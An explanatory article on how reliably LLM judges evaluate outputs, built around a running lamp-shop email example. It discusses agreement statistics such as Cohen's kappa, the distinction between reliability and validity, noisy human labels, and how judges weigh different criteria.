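# How reliably language models judge the quality of outputs, compared with what users want

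## How does a language model judge an output, and what would count as judging well?

A model judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate outputs, usually those of another model. Researchers also call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". The output can be an essay, a summary, code or a chatbot's reply. The judge returns a grade, a label or a choice between candidates, often with a paragraph of reasons. Laboratories use these judges to rank models and train new ones. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites hundreds of documented deployments in industry.

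The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever someone asks a chatbot which of two texts is better. Suppose a lamp shop owner has to answer a customer whose lamp arrived with a cracked shade, and a chatbot has written two replies. Draft A apologizes and says a new shade goes out today, in four blunt sentences. Draft B has three paragraphs, with a warm apology, an account of how couriers handle fragile parcels and a numbered list of next steps. The owner pastes both into a chat window and asks which one to send.

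### What goes in and what comes out

The owner's question is a general prompt, with no criteria specific to the task. The prompts that researchers use are longer, though often hardly more specific. A widely used one comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). It instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and choose the answer that better follows the user's instructions, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model must give a short explanation, ignore the order and length of the answers, and finish with a fixed code for A, B or a tie. The user's question and the two answers come after these instructions.

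With the emails in those slots, the model might output a few sentences to the effect that both drafts deal with the broken shade and B is more thorough and sympathetic, and then the code for B.

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the procedure as a formula:

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the material to evaluate and C is the context around it, such as the instructions, any criteria and the earlier conversation. ⊕ joins them into one input, P is the model's probability distribution over possible continuations, and E is the resulting evaluation. The formula is simple, but it shows that the judge can use only x, C and what the model learned in training. The shop owner knows that the courier pays for breakages only if it receives a photograph, but neither the drafts nor the rest of the prompt mention this, so it can't affect the verdict.

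The verdict is also generated text. The model writes its explanation first, then a letter that depends on that explanation. A program usually has to find the verdict afterwards, and a rule written to find "Response 1 is better" can miss "The better one is response 1", which is why judges use fixed codes.

### Comparing, scoring and choosing from a list

The owner asked for a pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two outputs and picks the better one or declares a tie. Gu and colleagues describe versions that force a choice, versions that allow a tie, and versions that distinguish a tie between two good answers from a tie between two bad ones. The last kind would help the owner, who should send neither draft if both are bad.

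The number of verdicts needed for pairwise comparison grows quickly with the number of candidates. Comparing every pair among n candidates takes n(n − 1)/2 verdicts, which is 45 for ten candidates and 4,950 for a hundred. Showing the judge each pair in both orders doubles the total.

In direct scoring, the judge sees each output on its own and gives it one verdict, which can be a grade or just a pass or fail. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?*, asked ChatGPT to score news summaries from 0 to 100 on one quality at a time, such as fluency, with a one-sentence definition of that quality in the prompt. Scores are convenient for setting a threshold, for instance to discard everything below 7 out of 10. Zheng and colleagues warn that scores may miss small differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes.

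A model's judgment can also depend partly on whether it is asked to score answers or compare them. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, had Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B score answers on a five-point scale and also compare them in pairs. In about 23% of pairs the results conflicted, either because the answer with the lower score won the comparison or because two answers with equal scores did not tie. They attribute most of these conflicts to the coarse scale, on which two answers of different quality can both receive a 4. They also found circular results, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A.

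If the owner requests a third draft, C, and asks the judge to pick the best of the three, the judge is choosing from a list. This takes one prompt, whereas comparing every pair would take three.

Any of these formats can also include a rubric or a reference answer. A rubric is a written list of criteria, sometimes with points. For example, the email should give the right deadline for returns, ask for a photograph and stay under 120 words. A reference answer is a known good answer that the judge can compare with the candidates. It can help a lot when a question has one right answer. On ten mathematics questions, each tried in both orders, Zheng and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. The failures fell to 3 of 20 when the prompt also contained a solution that GPT-4 had worked out without seeing the candidates. For news summaries, however,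 Wang, Liang and colleagues found that adding a human-written reference did not improve the average match with human ratings, perhaps because one article allows many good summaries.

### What people do with the verdicts

A single verdict is enough to choose which email to send, but people more often add up many verdicts. Suppose the owner wants one prompt to use for all complaint emails and has two candidates. The owner runs both on 50 old complaints and has a judge compare each pair of results. If one prompt wins 29 times, loses 16 times and ties 5 times, its win rate is 58% of all comparisons, or 64% of those with a winner.

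Researchers rank whole systems the same way. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of one fixed reference model and ranked the models by win rate. They also used simulated preferences from language models to train a new model to produce what the judges had preferred. Others use judges to label or filter training data, or to select the best of several answers before the user sees any.

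The effect of a poor verdict differs a good deal across these uses. A poor verdict on the lamp email results in one slightly worse email, but in training, the new model learns to satisfy any consistent quirk of the judge.

### Why the practice took off in 2023

Before using language models as judges, researchers mostly scored generated text with metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU, which count the words and phrases an output shares with a reference text. Such a metric gives "Your refund will arrive on Friday" a low score against "You'll have the money back by the end of the week" because the sentences share almost no words, even though they mean nearly the same thing.

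This weakness became obvious once models stopped imitating reference texts. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared summaries from OpenAI's GPT-3 with those from systems trained on standard summary datasets. GPT-3 scored about 7 points lower on a version of ROUGE, and researchers in the field had taken a gap of 5 points to reflect a real human preference. Yet people preferred GPT-3's summaries, which were voted best or tied for best by majority vote for 58% of CNN articles, compared with 36% for the strongest rival.

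The alternative, asking people directly, was slow and expensive. Dubois and colleagues obtained simulated preferences on 1,000 outputs for $6, about a fiftieth of what human annotators cost. Early results also looked good. In March 2023, Wang, Liang and colleagues reported that ChatGPT's scores for summaries had an average rank correlation of about 0.43 with human ratings, compared with about 0.2 for ROUGE.

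That same month the Vicuna Team (2023), a group of students and academics releasing an open chatbot, had GPT-4 grade answers to 80 questions on a ten-point scale. Their model scored 638 points in total and ChatGPT scored 693, which led to the headline claim that their model had over 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". Several of its members then joined the more systematic study by Zheng and colleagues, which compared GPT-4's judgments with thousands of human votes.

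### Three standards for a verdict

Whether the judge was right to choose draft B for the lamp customer depends on which of at least three meanings of "better" we use.

It could mean what this user wants. The shop owner has written short, dry emails for ten years, and regular customers expect them. Draft A sounds like the owner, and the owner likes it best.

It could also mean what people prefer on average. If a hundred strangers saw the three drafts, perhaps 55 would choose B, which is warm and looks thorough. Pooled votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better reply, measure this kind of preference.

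Or it could mean that the output is correct and achieves its task. Draft B gives the customer 14 days to return the lamp, while the shop allows 30. Draft A doesn't ask for the photograph, so the courier will refuse to pay. Draft C is the best by this standard because, although it's a little dull, it has the right deadline and asks for the photograph.

Individual users' preferences also differ widely from the average in real data. Goyal and colleagues gave three people the same summaries and told them to go by their own taste. GPT-3 was the clear winner overall, but all three people agreed on it for fewer than 30% of the articles. For more than 60% of the articles, at least one person gave a top vote to a system that lost overall. A judge that always matched the majority would therefore still have disagreed with at least one person on most articles.

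A model can also be good at predicting which answer people prefer but poor at identifying which is correct. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer human experts preferred, and on JudgeBench, where they record which answer is objectively correct. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

Achieving the task takes more than being correct, and whether an output achieves it is often unknown when the judge gives its verdict. It may be weeks before anyone knows whether the courier pays or the customer orders again. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish a summary's textual qualities, such as coherence, from its usefulness in a further task. They want anyone who sets up a judge to write down what the evaluation is about, who it is for and how people will use it.

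The standards overlap. The owner would probably switch to draft C if told about the photograph, so "what the user wants" can mean either a first reaction or a choice made after learning the facts. A general prompt doesn't specify which standard or which of these meanings to use. Zheng and colleagues list accuracy alongside creativity in their prompt and ask for a single letter as the verdict. They acknowledge that their study combines several dimensions of helpfulness into one measure.

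### Reliability and validity

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy will show 72 every time a 70-kilo person steps on it. The scale is reliable because it gives the same result for the same thing, but it is not a valid measure of weight because the result is wrong. A second scale shows 67, 70 and 73 for the same person. It is right on average, but its readings vary too much to rely on any one of them.

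A reading is the true value plus a constant, or systematic, error and a random error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where random error is a problem of reliability and systematic error is a problem of validity. Averaging reduces only the random error. Many readings from the second scale average close to 70, but a thousand readings from the first still average 72. Likewise, asking a judge the same question five times and taking the majority verdict makes the result more consistent but doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. Norman and colleagues give the extreme case of a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first. If the order were fixed, it would give the same verdict every time.

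The scale analogy makes judges look better than they are in one respect, because a scale that adds two kilos to everybody still ranks people correctly by weight. Similarly, a judge that gave every email one point too many would let some emails wrongly reach a pass mark of 7, but it would still rank them correctly. Comparisons are harmed by uneven errors, such as an extra point for numbered lists, which would raise draft B's score but not draft A's.

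According to *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant substance alone, and change it when a small edit alters that substance. For example, a judge of correctness should ignore a rewording of draft C's apology but respond if the draft's 30 days is changed to 14. In tests, seven judges scored an average of 0.945 for keeping their verdicts when the substance stayed the same, but only 0.319 for responding when it changed.

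Some papers don't separate reliability from validity. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts validity as one component of reliability, and Gu and colleagues include alignment with human judgment in their definition of reliability. Calling a judge "reliable" can therefore mean that its judgments are stable, that they are right, or both.

A judge's validity also depends on what it is meant to measure. A judge that predicts the average vote well may be a poor guide to correctness or to one shop owner's taste. Early studies mostly checked their judges by correlating the scores with human ratings. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the human ratings may also be poor measures, since the people who gave them often worked from vague instructions. Even when the instructions were clear, researchers did not always give them to the model judges.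 Annotators for SummEval, a standard collection of human-rated summaries, had a written definition of fluency, but only one of three papers that tested model judges on SummEval gave the judge that definition.

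## How often do model judges agree with people?

Confidence in model judges comes largely from one 2023 result. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and human raters picked the same answer in more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as two human raters did. Both figures exclude the roughly one-third of comparisons in which either judge called a tie.

### GPT-4 and 58 human raters

MT-Bench, the test behind this result, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include creative writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered them, from GPT-4 down to Meta's much weaker LLaMA-13B, and 58 people compared the answers in pairs, casting about 3,000 votes. Most were graduate students, and Zheng and colleagues call them experts because they were more skilled than average crowd workers.

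GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped. An answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times. If the verdict flipped with the order, Zheng and colleagues recorded a tie. They calculated agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges, such as GPT-4 and a person, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

| | Ties counted | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
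| GPT-4 and a person, first question | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, first question | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a person, follow-up | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, follow-up | 67% | 82% |
| Two random judges | 33% | 50% |

With ties excluded (right-hand column), GPT-4 agreed with a person slightly more often than another person did. With ties included (left-hand column), its lead shrank to three points on the first question and disappeared on the follow-up. Including ties lowered agreement by much more than any difference between GPT-4 and people. In many disagreements, evidently, one judge picked a winner and the other called a tie.

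Leaving out ties also makes weak judges look better. Zheng and colleagues ran a second test on about 3,000 votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 87% of the time when ties were left out and 64% when they were included. Agreement fell from 83% to 54% for the older GPT-3.5, and from 84% to 53% for an early version of Anthropic's Claude. These two weaker judges changed their verdict more often when the order of the answers was swapped, and those cases were counted as ties, so the higher figures exclude them.

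Agreement also depends on which models wrote the answers. GPT-4 and people agreed about 70% of the time when the two models had similar win rates, even with ties excluded, and nearly every time when the models were far apart in quality. A test with many pairs of unequal quality will therefore show higher agreement than someone choosing between two good drafts should expect.

### Cohen's kappa

Two judges who toss coins agree half the time, so 50% agreement on a choice between two answers is worth nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

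κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose the lamp shop owner takes 100 old complaints, compares the replies that two prompts produced, and has a model judge do the same. The results might look like this:

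| | Judge: prompt 1 | Judge: prompt 2 | Judge: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner: prompt 1 | 31 | 6 | 3 | 40 |
| Owner: prompt 2 | 6 | 31 | 3 | 40 |
| Owner: tie | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 45 | 10 | 100 |

The owner and the judge agree on 31 + 31 + 4 = 66 of the 100 complaints, so p_o is 0.66. The owner picks prompt 1 on 40% of complaints and the judge on 45%, so by chance both would pick it on 0.40 × 0.45 = 18% of them. The rates are the same for prompt 2, which adds another 18%, and ties add 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%. Chance agreement, p_e, is therefore 0.38, and kappa is (0.66 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.45.

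If we leave out every complaint on which either of them called a tie, 74 remain, and they agree on 62 of those, or 84%. Chance agreement is now 50%, and kappa rises to 0.68. The judge's verdicts haven't changed, but its agreement has moved from "moderate" to "substantial" on a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 and many papers still use.

Kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree, if nearly all items deserve the same label. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators checked whether particular steps occurred in models' reasoning about human rights cases. They agreed 97% of the time, but a version of kappa for several raters was only 0.14. Almost every step was present, so annotators who labelled steps at random, but chose "present" as often as these three did, would have agreed about 96.5% of the time, leaving almost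 no room to do better than chance. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports that kappa was unstable for the same reason when raters scored extracted legal arguments, most of which got the same score. It instead uses Gwet's AC2, a coefficient that is less affected by lopsided labels and never fell below 0.93 on the same kind of data. A low kappa can therefore mean either that the raters disagree or that the test contains too few difficult cases to tell whether they do.

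### Twenty-one judges in 2026

Norman and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in March and April 2026, with 21 judges from nine providers. They used the human votes from MT-Bench, the correctness labels from JudgeBench, and RewardBench's 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. The judges gave about 541,000 verdicts, including repeated runs and runs with the order of the answers swapped. The researchers switched off or limited the extended reasoning that newer models can do before answering, so the results may not reflect how those models judge with it on.

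On 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons, the judges' raw agreement with people ranged from 0.79 to 0.85, but kappa ranged from only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues call this difference "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. They argue that MT-Bench has three possible verdicts in roughly equal numbers, so chance agreement is about one third, and a raw agreement of 0.80 to 0.85 corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

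The formula doesn't give that result. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, and a raw agreement of 0.849. With chance agreement at one third, a raw agreement of 0.849 gives

κ = (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77

With balanced labels, chance agreement (p_e) would be 0.333, so a kappa of 0.511 implies a raw agreement of 0.511 × 0.667 + 0.333 = 0.67. For the correction for chance alone to reduce 0.849 to 0.511, p_e would have to be much higher, at 0.69. That would happen if, for example, people and the judge each gave one particular verdict, the same for both, on about four comparisons in five.

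The two numbers probably cover different comparisons. Norman and colleagues exclude comparisons that people called a tie from raw agreement. They mention no such exclusion for kappa, and they list A, B and tie as the verdicts on MT-Bench. If kappa does count ties, including them lowers Gemini's agreement from 0.849 to about 0.67, and correcting for chance then lowers it to 0.511. Each step accounts for about half of the gap.

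The 2023 votes support this reading. With ties, GPT-4's 66% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49 at a chance rate of one third, close to what the best judges of 2026 achieved. Without ties, its 85% agreement gives 0.70 at a chance rate of one half. Results on RewardBench, whose labels contain no ties, also support this reading. Gemini's raw agreement of 0.956 should give a kappa of about 0.91, and Norman and colleagues report 0.898. OpenAI's GPT-4o should get 0.77 and got 0.745. The average gap between raw agreement and kappa is about 10 points on RewardBench, compared with 39 on MT-Bench.

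Norman and colleagues are right that kappa should be reported alongside raw agreement. But about half of their 39-point gap between the two comes from judges and people disagreeing over when two answers are equally good, so the gap doesn't show that 39 points of agreement are due to luck. How much this disagreement matters depends on how the judge is used. If the shop owner finds two emails equally good and the judge prefers one, sending that one does no harm. But if the owner uses the judge to test whether a new prompt improves on the old one, a judge that repeatedly prefers one of two equally good emails can report an improvement that the owner wouldn't see.

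Judges have also made little progress on MT-Bench. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a kappa of 0.451, and GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had 0.457, although the newer model did far better on JudgeBench's questions of correctness. Disagreement among the human voters may limit the score. Two people who agree on 63% to 67% of comparisons, as Zheng and colleagues' raters did, have a kappa of about 0.45 to 0.5 with each other, so even a perfect judge would have little room to score higher.

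### How agreement varies by task

Agreement between models and people varies widely by task, which a single average hides. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) collected 20 datasets with human judgments and had 11 models judge the same items. They called the collection JUDGE-BENCH, a name easily confused with that of another benchmark. Where possible, they gave the models the same instructions as the human raters. For graded ratings, they measured rank correlation, which is 1 when the model and people put the items in the same order. For categories such as yes and no, they used kappa.

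They also estimated how well a single human rater matched the combined verdict of all the raters, as a rough upper limit for the models. These are some of the results for GPT-4o, which had the highest average on graded ratings:

| What people judged | Measure | GPT-4o | Single person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of generated recipes | correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| English–German translations (2020) | correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
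| Chatbot replies in Topical Chat, graded | correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Whether a summary is faithful to its source | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Chatbot replies in Topical Chat, by category | kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o matched the combined human judgment of recipes better than a typical rater did, and it came close to a typical rater on the faithfulness of summaries. It was barely better than chance at sorting the chatbot replies into categories, although people largely agreed about them, and it was worse than chance on safety. Its average kappa across all the categorical datasets was 0.28.

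Some of the worst results partly reflect the setup. Models sometimes refused to judge sensitive material or gave an explanation instead of a verdict, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each unusable reply with a random one. They also told the models not to explain their answers, though letting them reason first didn't reliably help. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher on several of these tasks. In the human column, people did reasonably well on some tasks that GPT-4o failed, so the choice of tasks alone probably doesn't explain the spread in results.

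Every model matched non-experts better than experts on graded ratings. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features, which models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria from their field, but they call this explanation speculative. Across the models, agreement with people was also higher on human-written text than on text from other models, which is what most model judges evaluate. The datasets differ in other ways, so the origin of the text may not fully explain this gap.

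### Why correlation isn't enough

Many studies report only correlation, which doesn't measure whether the judge uses the scale as people do. If a judge gives every email two points fewer than the shop owner does, it still ranks the emails in the same order, and its correlation with the owner is 1 even though their scores never match.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models whose scores correlate with people's also agree with them. Three trained annotators and 54 models compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and gave each one 0, 0.5 or 1 point. The scores of 36 models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. The researchers then added each model to the group of three annotators and calculated agreement (kappa) for every pair. A model passed if its average kappa was no more than one standard deviation below the human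 average. Only 27 models passed, so nine of the 36 with a high correlation failed.

The nine models may have failed only narrowly. The standard deviation is very small and comes from only three numbers, one for each pair of annotators. One model counts as "super-consistent", which Han and colleagues define as exceeding typical human agreement, with a kappa of 0.813 compared with an average of 0.801 between people. The general point about correlation holds wherever the cutoff is set.

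In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Mistral Large rate the coherence of 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the human ones, which many researchers would call moderate. But the model never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, so anyone using it to find excellent summaries would have found almost none, even though about a quarter of the summaries had a median human rating of 5.

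Agreement also depends on the kind of task. Han and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.80 with each other because they had a reference answer and a narrow question. Zheng and colleagues' raters, who chose the better of two chatbot answers, reached about 0.45 to 0.5. A judge with a kappa of 0.5 would be far below human level on the first task and about at human level on the second.

### Have judges reached the human ceiling?

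Researchers often treat agreement between people as a ceiling for judges, since it seems unfair to expect a judge to agree with either of two people on 90% of comparisons when they agree with each other on only 63%. Several recent studies find that judges have reached this ceiling or come close. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts and several models marked whether answers to professional questions met each criterion in a rubric. OpenAI's o4-mini had an average kappa of 0.60 with the experts, and the experts had a kappa of 0.59 with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports agreement of 0.71 between its judge and people, and 0.76 between people, on whether a chatbot's reply broke a given rule.

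In a political science paper, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 published studies and sampled 100 texts for each. The three researchers labelled every text separately, without discussing hard cases, and 13 models and 165 crowd workers followed the same written instructions. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The crowd workers agreed with them noticeably less often, so whether a model reaches "human level" depends a good deal on which humans it is compared with.

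Nakamura and colleagues also found that on texts where the researchers disagreed with each other, the models disagreed more too, both with the researchers and among themselves. When they clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose among people and between people and models. They conclude that much disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and that a human label shouldn't automatically be treated as correct when a model disagrees with it. This is a strong argument for their kind of task. But deciding whether a speech mentions a topic is easier to specify than deciding which of two emails is better, and the same evidence would be harder to get for open-ended quality judgments.

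#### Unfair comparisons

Some claims of human-level judging compare a judge with a group and people with individuals. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of language skills, the average score of three model judges had a correlation of 0.78 with the average score of three people. Single people had a correlation of about 0.71 with each other, which seems to put the judges ahead. But averaging removes random error from both panels. Under the standard Spearman–Brown formula, the averages of two panels of k interchangeable raters should have a correlation of

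k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where r is the correlation between individuals. For three raters and r = 0.71 this gives 0.88. A second panel of three people would therefore probably have matched the first better than the models did.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) makes a milder version of the same comparison. Its judges had kappas of 0.77 to 0.84 with the combined labels of five experts, within the range that pairs of experts reached with each other. Combined labels are less noisy than one expert's, which favours the judges. The paper also reports the judges' agreement with individual experts, which is a fairer comparison and still looks good, at 0.66 to 0.88.

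#### When noisy labels hide mistakes

Even a fair comparison with how often people agree with each other can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose there are 100 pairs of emails without ties, and everyone agrees which email is better in 60 of them. The judge gets 54 of those 60 right. On each of the other 40 pairs, 70% of people prefer one email and 30% prefer the other. Two random people agree on all 60 clear pairs and on 58% of the contested ones (0.7² + 0.3²), which makes 83% overall. If the judge always picks the more popular email on the contested pairs, it agrees with a random person on 70% of them, and on 82% of all pairs. Its total is almost the same as the human one, even though it made six mistakes that no person would make.

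The judge predicts majority taste well, which makes up for its mistakes. The same effect could explain why GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than they agreed with each other in 2023. Predicting majority taste wouldn't help a shop owner whose preference is in the 30% minority.

Elangovan and colleagues found this pattern in real data from MNLI, a collection in which five people labelled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Over all items, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet agreed with the human majority at 0.72 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, while people agreed with each other at 0.70. On the 58% of items where all five people gave the same label, however, the model's agreement with the majority was 0.83, while agreement among people was, by definition, 1.00. On the items that divided people most, the model's agreement was 0.37 and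 people's was 0.04.

Elangovan and colleagues take this as evidence that noisy labels create the illusion that models judge as well as people. In their simulation, even a judge that answers at random seems to agree with people more than people agree with each other, if enough of the items are uncertain. With two possible labels, this happens because when two people disagree on an item, their agreement is zero, but any third verdict must match one of them.

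The comparison with 1.00 is harsher on the judge than it looks, because choosing items on which five people agreed guarantees a perfect human score. A sixth person would sometimes have disagreed with the five too. The judge's raw agreement on these items is easier to interpret. It matched the unanimous label 89% of the time, so it contradicted all five people on about one item in nine. In a small sample of MT-Bench votes covering three pairs of models, GPT-4 matched the unanimous human verdict on 40 of 51 comparisons. These judges are old, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes, but overall agreement wouldn't show whether they do.

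None of this directly contradicts Nakamura and colleagues, whose evidence concerns disagreements over hard cases, where it is often unclear that anyone is wrong. A judge can be least predictable on texts that divide people and still make mistakes on texts they agree about. Mistakes on these easier cases are more worrying, because the person has good reason to trust their own view over the judge's.

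#### More than one acceptable answer

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) object to how researchers collect human verdicts. Most studies use forced choice, in which a rater must select one option even if two seem reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for a response set instead, meaning every option they consider reasonable.

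Suppose 100 customers see drafts A and B of the lamp email. Twenty would accept only A, twenty would accept only B, and sixty would be happy with either. When those sixty have to choose, 45 pick B because it is warmer and 15 pick A. B wins by 65 votes to 35, so a judge that picks A is marked wrong, even though 80 customers would accept A, the same number as would accept B.

Guerdan and colleagues describe this with a formula:

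O = F(E θ*)

θ* contains the shares of people who hold each response set, here 20%, 20% and 60%. E describes mistakes from inattention, which the example leaves out. F describes how people choose when they have to pick one option, and O is the resulting distribution of votes, 35% and 65%. Researchers usually see only O. If a model and a group of people accept the same options but lean different ways when forced to choose, O will show a disagreement that doesn't exist in θ*. A judge with quite different views can also match O simply because it leans the same way.

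This changes which judge looks best. The final version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with the help of response sets. When there are only two answers, an option such as "both are fine" can achieve much the same as a response set. MT-Bench let raters choose a tie, which is another reason to be wary of the 85% figure that leaves ties out.

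#### When people barely agree

On some tasks, people agree with each other so little that matching their level of agreement is weak evidence that a model judge is reliable. In a study of chatbots that offer emotional support, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the correlation between human raters at only about 0.45. They argue that human ratings can't serve as the standard for such conversations, and they ask for other evidence, such as whether judges from different developers rank the chatbots alike and whether the judges reproduce a known order of older and newer models.

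The five model judges agreed well as a group, which makes the rankings more reliable but can't replace evidence from people who have used the chatbots. Models trained on similar text could make the same mistakes about what comforts a grieving person and still agree just as well.

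## What does a general request to pick the best output leave out?

A judge can match a person's standard only if it can find out what that standard is. When the lamp shop owner pastes drafts A and B into a chat and asks which is better, the owner doesn't mention that brevity matters more than warmth, or that a wrong returns deadline should rule a draft out. A new employee might ask about these things first, but a model judge usually has to answer at once, so it relies on whatever standard it picked up in training. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) traces inconsistent verdicts partly to such prompts, which leave the criteria implicit in the model.

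A longer prompt doesn't necessarily solve this. Zheng and colleagues' prompt, for example, lists six qualities without weights, so the judge still has to decide how much each one counts.

### How judges weigh different qualities

Researchers can infer these weights from a judge's verdicts. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate qualities such as clarity, correctness and detail. They distinguish perception (which response the judge finds clearer or more detailed) from prioritization (how much that quality counts in the final choice). For each judge, they fitted a formula that predicts the overall choice from the judgments of single qualities:

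P(judge picks A) ≈ σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

Each d records which response has more of one quality, here +1 for A and −1 for B. Each w is the weight of that quality, b is any general leaning towards A, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns the total into a probability. With invented weights and b = 0, the lamp emails might look like this:

| Quality | Draft with more of it | Model judge's weight | Owner's weight |
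|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | A (+1) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Warmth | B (−1) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Detail | B (−1) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Total | | −1.2 | +1.0 |
| Probability of picking A | | 23% | 73% |

The owner and the judge agree completely about what the drafts are like, and they still usually choose different ones.

Cao and colleagues found that models often agree about the individual qualities of two responses but choose different winners. They left out two judges with severe position bias and compared the other 19 in pairs. Pairs that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of their definite judgments about single qualities, compared with 91.9% for pairs that chose the same winner. In one case, the 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two descriptions of a home workout, although all 19 found response B more specific and all 18 who gave a consistent answer about insight found response A more insightful.

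Each judge's fitted weights were stable when the researchers split the data in half, but the weights differed between judges. Google's open model Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and the older Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Replacing one with the other would therefore change the standard being applied, even if the general prompt stayed the same.

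The weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal workings, and the formula predicts only about 82% of its choices. When judges picked different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random answers. This is partly expected, since judges who disagree about which answer is right will tend to choose different winners. Still, it means the weights explain disagreements about taste better than disagreements about facts.

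### Naming the criteria doesn't fix the weights

Two studies from 2024 had already found that judges don't keep to the criteria in their prompts. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, suspected that vague definitions were to blame, so they first drew up a clear classification of 11 common aspects of text quality. They then tested how 18 types of edit, each targeting a particular aspect, changed the judges' scores. The judges still confused one criterion with another.

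*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) asked judges, in a single prompt, for an overall preference and for separate preferences on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Across the evaluated models, the style score correlated perfectly with the overall score, while the conciseness score correlated only weakly. The study concludes that judges implicitly favour style and completeness.

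That conclusion may be too strong, because a correlation doesn't show how much weight the judge gave to style. The models with the best style may also have been the best in other ways, and the study notes that the five factors aren't independent. A judge could also form an overall impression first and then give a style score to match it. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and it occurs in people too.

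*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the halo effect in 12 judges that scored essays on several traits. It defined halo as the correlation left between a judge's trait scores after statistically accounting for the essay's quality and the judge's severity. This correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. One group of trained human raters had almost no halo, and another had about as much as the average judge. The judges seemed to have more halo than people overall, but they had less when both scored essays on the same traits. These results show that models blur criteria together, but they don't show that models do it more than trained people.

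### When people don't yet know what they want

Interviews with practitioners suggest that users often lack a clear standard, whereas so far we have assumed that they have one and haven't written it down.

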